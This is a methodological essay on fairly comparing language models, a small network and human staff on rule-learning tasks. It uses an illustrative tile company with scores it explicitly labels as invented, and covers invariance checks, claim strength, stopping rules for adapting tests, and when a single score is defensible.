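| Test conditions (invented scores, % correct) | Staff | Language model | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure for everyone | 70 | 45 | 85 |
| Procedure adapted to each | 82 | 86 | 88 |
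| Adapted, with new rules and changing letters | 80 | 78 | 35 |

The network looks like the best learner in the first row, similar to the other two in the second, and far behind them in the third. The staff's scores hardly changed between the last two rows, so the new rules probably aren't much harder. The network had mostly learnt ten kinds of rule, which would be enough if customers only ever asked for those ten.

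The comparison between the last two rows uses each candidate as its own control. Rane and colleagues recommend this design and illustrate it with Pavlov's dogs, which learnt to salivate at a tone that came before food. Repeated feeding alone might also make a dog salivate more. Comparing the dog with a second one that gets only food is risky, because dogs differ in how much they salivate. It is better to play the same dog two tones and follow only one with food.

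One type of puzzle is still a narrow test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability with several task structures and formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. The company adds two tasks from its daily work. In the feedback task, the customer sends no examples and answers only "right" or "wrong" to proposed rows, up to ten times. In the quantities task, the candidate works out from past orders how many tiles of each colour a wall needs.

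| Task (invented scores, % correct) | Share of orders (%) | Staff | Language model | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 60 | 80 | 78 | 35 |
| Feedback | 30 | 76 | 58 | 20 |
| Quantities | 10 | 62 | 84 | 15 |

The staff and the language model are close on examples, but the staff are much better with feedback and the model is much better with quantities.

### Errors, learning and invariance

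The company now looks at the mistakes. The staff mostly make slips on long rows. The network tends to apply whichever of its ten practised rules looks most similar. The language model fails mainly when a rule depends on a tile's position. In the feedback task, successful staff usually need four attempts and the model needs seven. The extra attempts matter if customers are impatient.

Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because people can plan around the failures. Measuring predictability requires more than one run. *Just aware enough* suggests measuring consistency across trials, robustness under worse conditions, and flexibility in new ones.

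*CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments from over 30 laboratories, compares models with people without scoring either as right or wrong. It examines whether a model reproduces the pattern of human answers, including how much they vary. This is useful for studying how a model resembles people, but users don't always want resemblance. For example, a model that makes different mistakes from the staff is better for checking their work.

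The last step is to check whether the puzzles measure the same ability in people and in language models, which Sühr and colleagues consider necessary before treating the two groups' scores as equivalent. This check requires a population of people and a population of models. Running one model 100 times doesn't provide a population of models, because the runs differ mostly by luck rather than ability. The company therefore gives the 60 examples puzzles to 40 other language models.

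Even language models don't automatically form one group for comparison. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), language models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire in the role of particular people. Between any two models, 16 to 22 of the items related differently to the traits they were supposed to measure. Ability tests may be more consistent across models, but researchers need to check.

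The company looks for puzzles that are harder for models than for people with the same total score. It finds nine, eight of which involve position. Dropping these puzzles would make the scores look more comparable but would hide a real weakness, so the company reports results for position rules and other rules separately.

| Kind of rule (invented scores) | Puzzles | Staff (%) | Language model (%) |
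|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 40 | 79 | 91 |
| Position | 20 | 82 | 52 |
| All | 60 | 80 | 78 |

The near tie on examples was an average of two large differences in opposite directions.

This check can't detect a bias that affects every puzzle equally. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faced a related problem when it compared versions of one benchmark in different languages. The usual method requires groups matched on ability, but the language of the test itself changed how well models did, so the paper instead compared how the questions ranked by difficulty in each language. A similar ranking for people and models would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that equal scores mean equal ability.

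### Which results support which claims

The same scores can support some claims but not others. The table lists the claims from least to most demanding.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a task under stated conditions | Success that survives controls for shortcuts | The language model solves 91% of colour puzzles when it receives the rows as letters |
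| One system dominates another | Scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one, with fair conditions for both | The staff and the language model both beat the network on all three tasks |
| One ranks higher under stated weights | A reason for the weights | The staff lead the language model by 77.0 to 72.6 when tasks count in proportion to orders |
| One is better by a stated amount | A meaningful unit and a margin of error | The staff satisfy 18 more customers in every 100 on the feedback task |

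The last claim is about customers, not rule-learning ability. To say how much more of that ability the staff have, the company would need measurement invariance and a scale on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability.

Claims about failure should be just as specific. The network scored well below 70 per cent on new kinds of rule under the conditions tried, but this doesn't show that it can't learn them. A claim that two systems are equal also needs positive evidence. Suppose the company decides that a gap of five points would matter, and the 90 per cent interval for the gap on examples runs from two points in the language model's favour to six in the staff's. The company can't say that the staff are better, because the interval includes zero, but it can't call the two equivalent either, because the gap could be more than five points. Goto recommends formal equivalence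 tests for this comparison instead of treating a non-significant difference as no difference.

The share of people an AI system dominates is easy to overstate. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of educated adults on ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning. They describe a system above the median on all ten as matching at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system dominates a person only if it beats them on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would dominate about one person in 1,000. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but still below half unless the same people were below the median on every faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would dominate at least 90 per cent of people, because at most 1 per cent beat it on each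 faculty.

A report should let readers check which of these claims the evidence supports. The company would publish its original plan, every condition it tried (including those that made no difference), the puzzles or a sample of them, and how it recruited and prepared the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers whose evaluations have no human baseline to explain why and to give another point of reference. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which consolidates recommendations from many sources, finds that these recommendations focus far more on poor disclosure than on how testers run evaluations. Disclosure is necessary, but even a perfectly documented version of the company's first test would have ranked the network first, because the test used familiar rules.

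### When to stop adapting

An obvious objection is that adapting a test never ends, because there is always another prompt, scaffold or training method to try.

A stopping rule can settle this in practice. Before the final test, the testers list the plausible obstacles for each system and give every system a similar budget for adjustments. Otherwise, a system may win because it was tuned more. That was a risk in the comparison where Q-learning was tried with 400 settings and people got only instructions. The testers make the adjustments on practice problems that won't appear in the final test. One tester tries to raise the score, while another looks for shortcuts. They stop when ten changes in a row, including some combinations, have not moved the score enough to affect the decision.

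Ten is a judgement with some basis. If a quarter of all plausible changes would make an important difference, ten chosen at random would all fail only about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰). Testers usually try the most promising changes first, which makes ten failures more convincing. But they may also all overlook the same kind of change, as pigeon researchers did for decades. The verdict should therefore carry a date, and anyone should be able to reopen it, but only by naming a specific change and showing that it helps on the practice problems.

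Testers can sometimes stop sooner. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action is justified under each. The language model may be unable to learn position rules, or it may need a better prompt that nobody has found. In either case, the company should give those orders to its staff for now.

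The rule should be stricter for dangerous abilities, because people who want to misuse a model will keep trying long after the testers have stopped. A tile company, by contrast, loses little by missing a clever prompt.

### When one number is defensible

Decision-makers may object that they can't use a page of separate scores, because a buyer has to choose one system and a regulator has to set a threshold.

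A single number is defensible when the weights come from the decision being made, strength on one task can make up for weakness on another, and the ranking stays the same under any reasonable change in the weights. The company takes its weights from its orders. With equal weights, the language model would lead by 73.3 to 72.7. But if examples remain at 60 per cent of orders, the staff lead unless quantities exceed 21 per cent of orders, about twice their current share. The company can report this 21 per cent threshold next to the total, so that readers with a different mix of orders can tell whether the ranking still holds.

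When a task is essential, strength on other tasks shouldn't make up for weakness on it, so a minimum score for that task works better than an average. For example, a system that translates medical notes fluently but often gets the dose wrong should fail, whatever its average. Even a sound total score is best used to draw up a shortlist, which is how Prunty and colleagues recommend using their weighted scores.

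A single number can also hide the best decision. The staff have the higher total, but the company could divide the work between the candidates. If the language model handled colour rules and quantities, and the staff handled position rules and feedback, the weighted score would rise from 77 to 84. But somebody would have to recognise which kind of rule an order involved before anyone had solved it.
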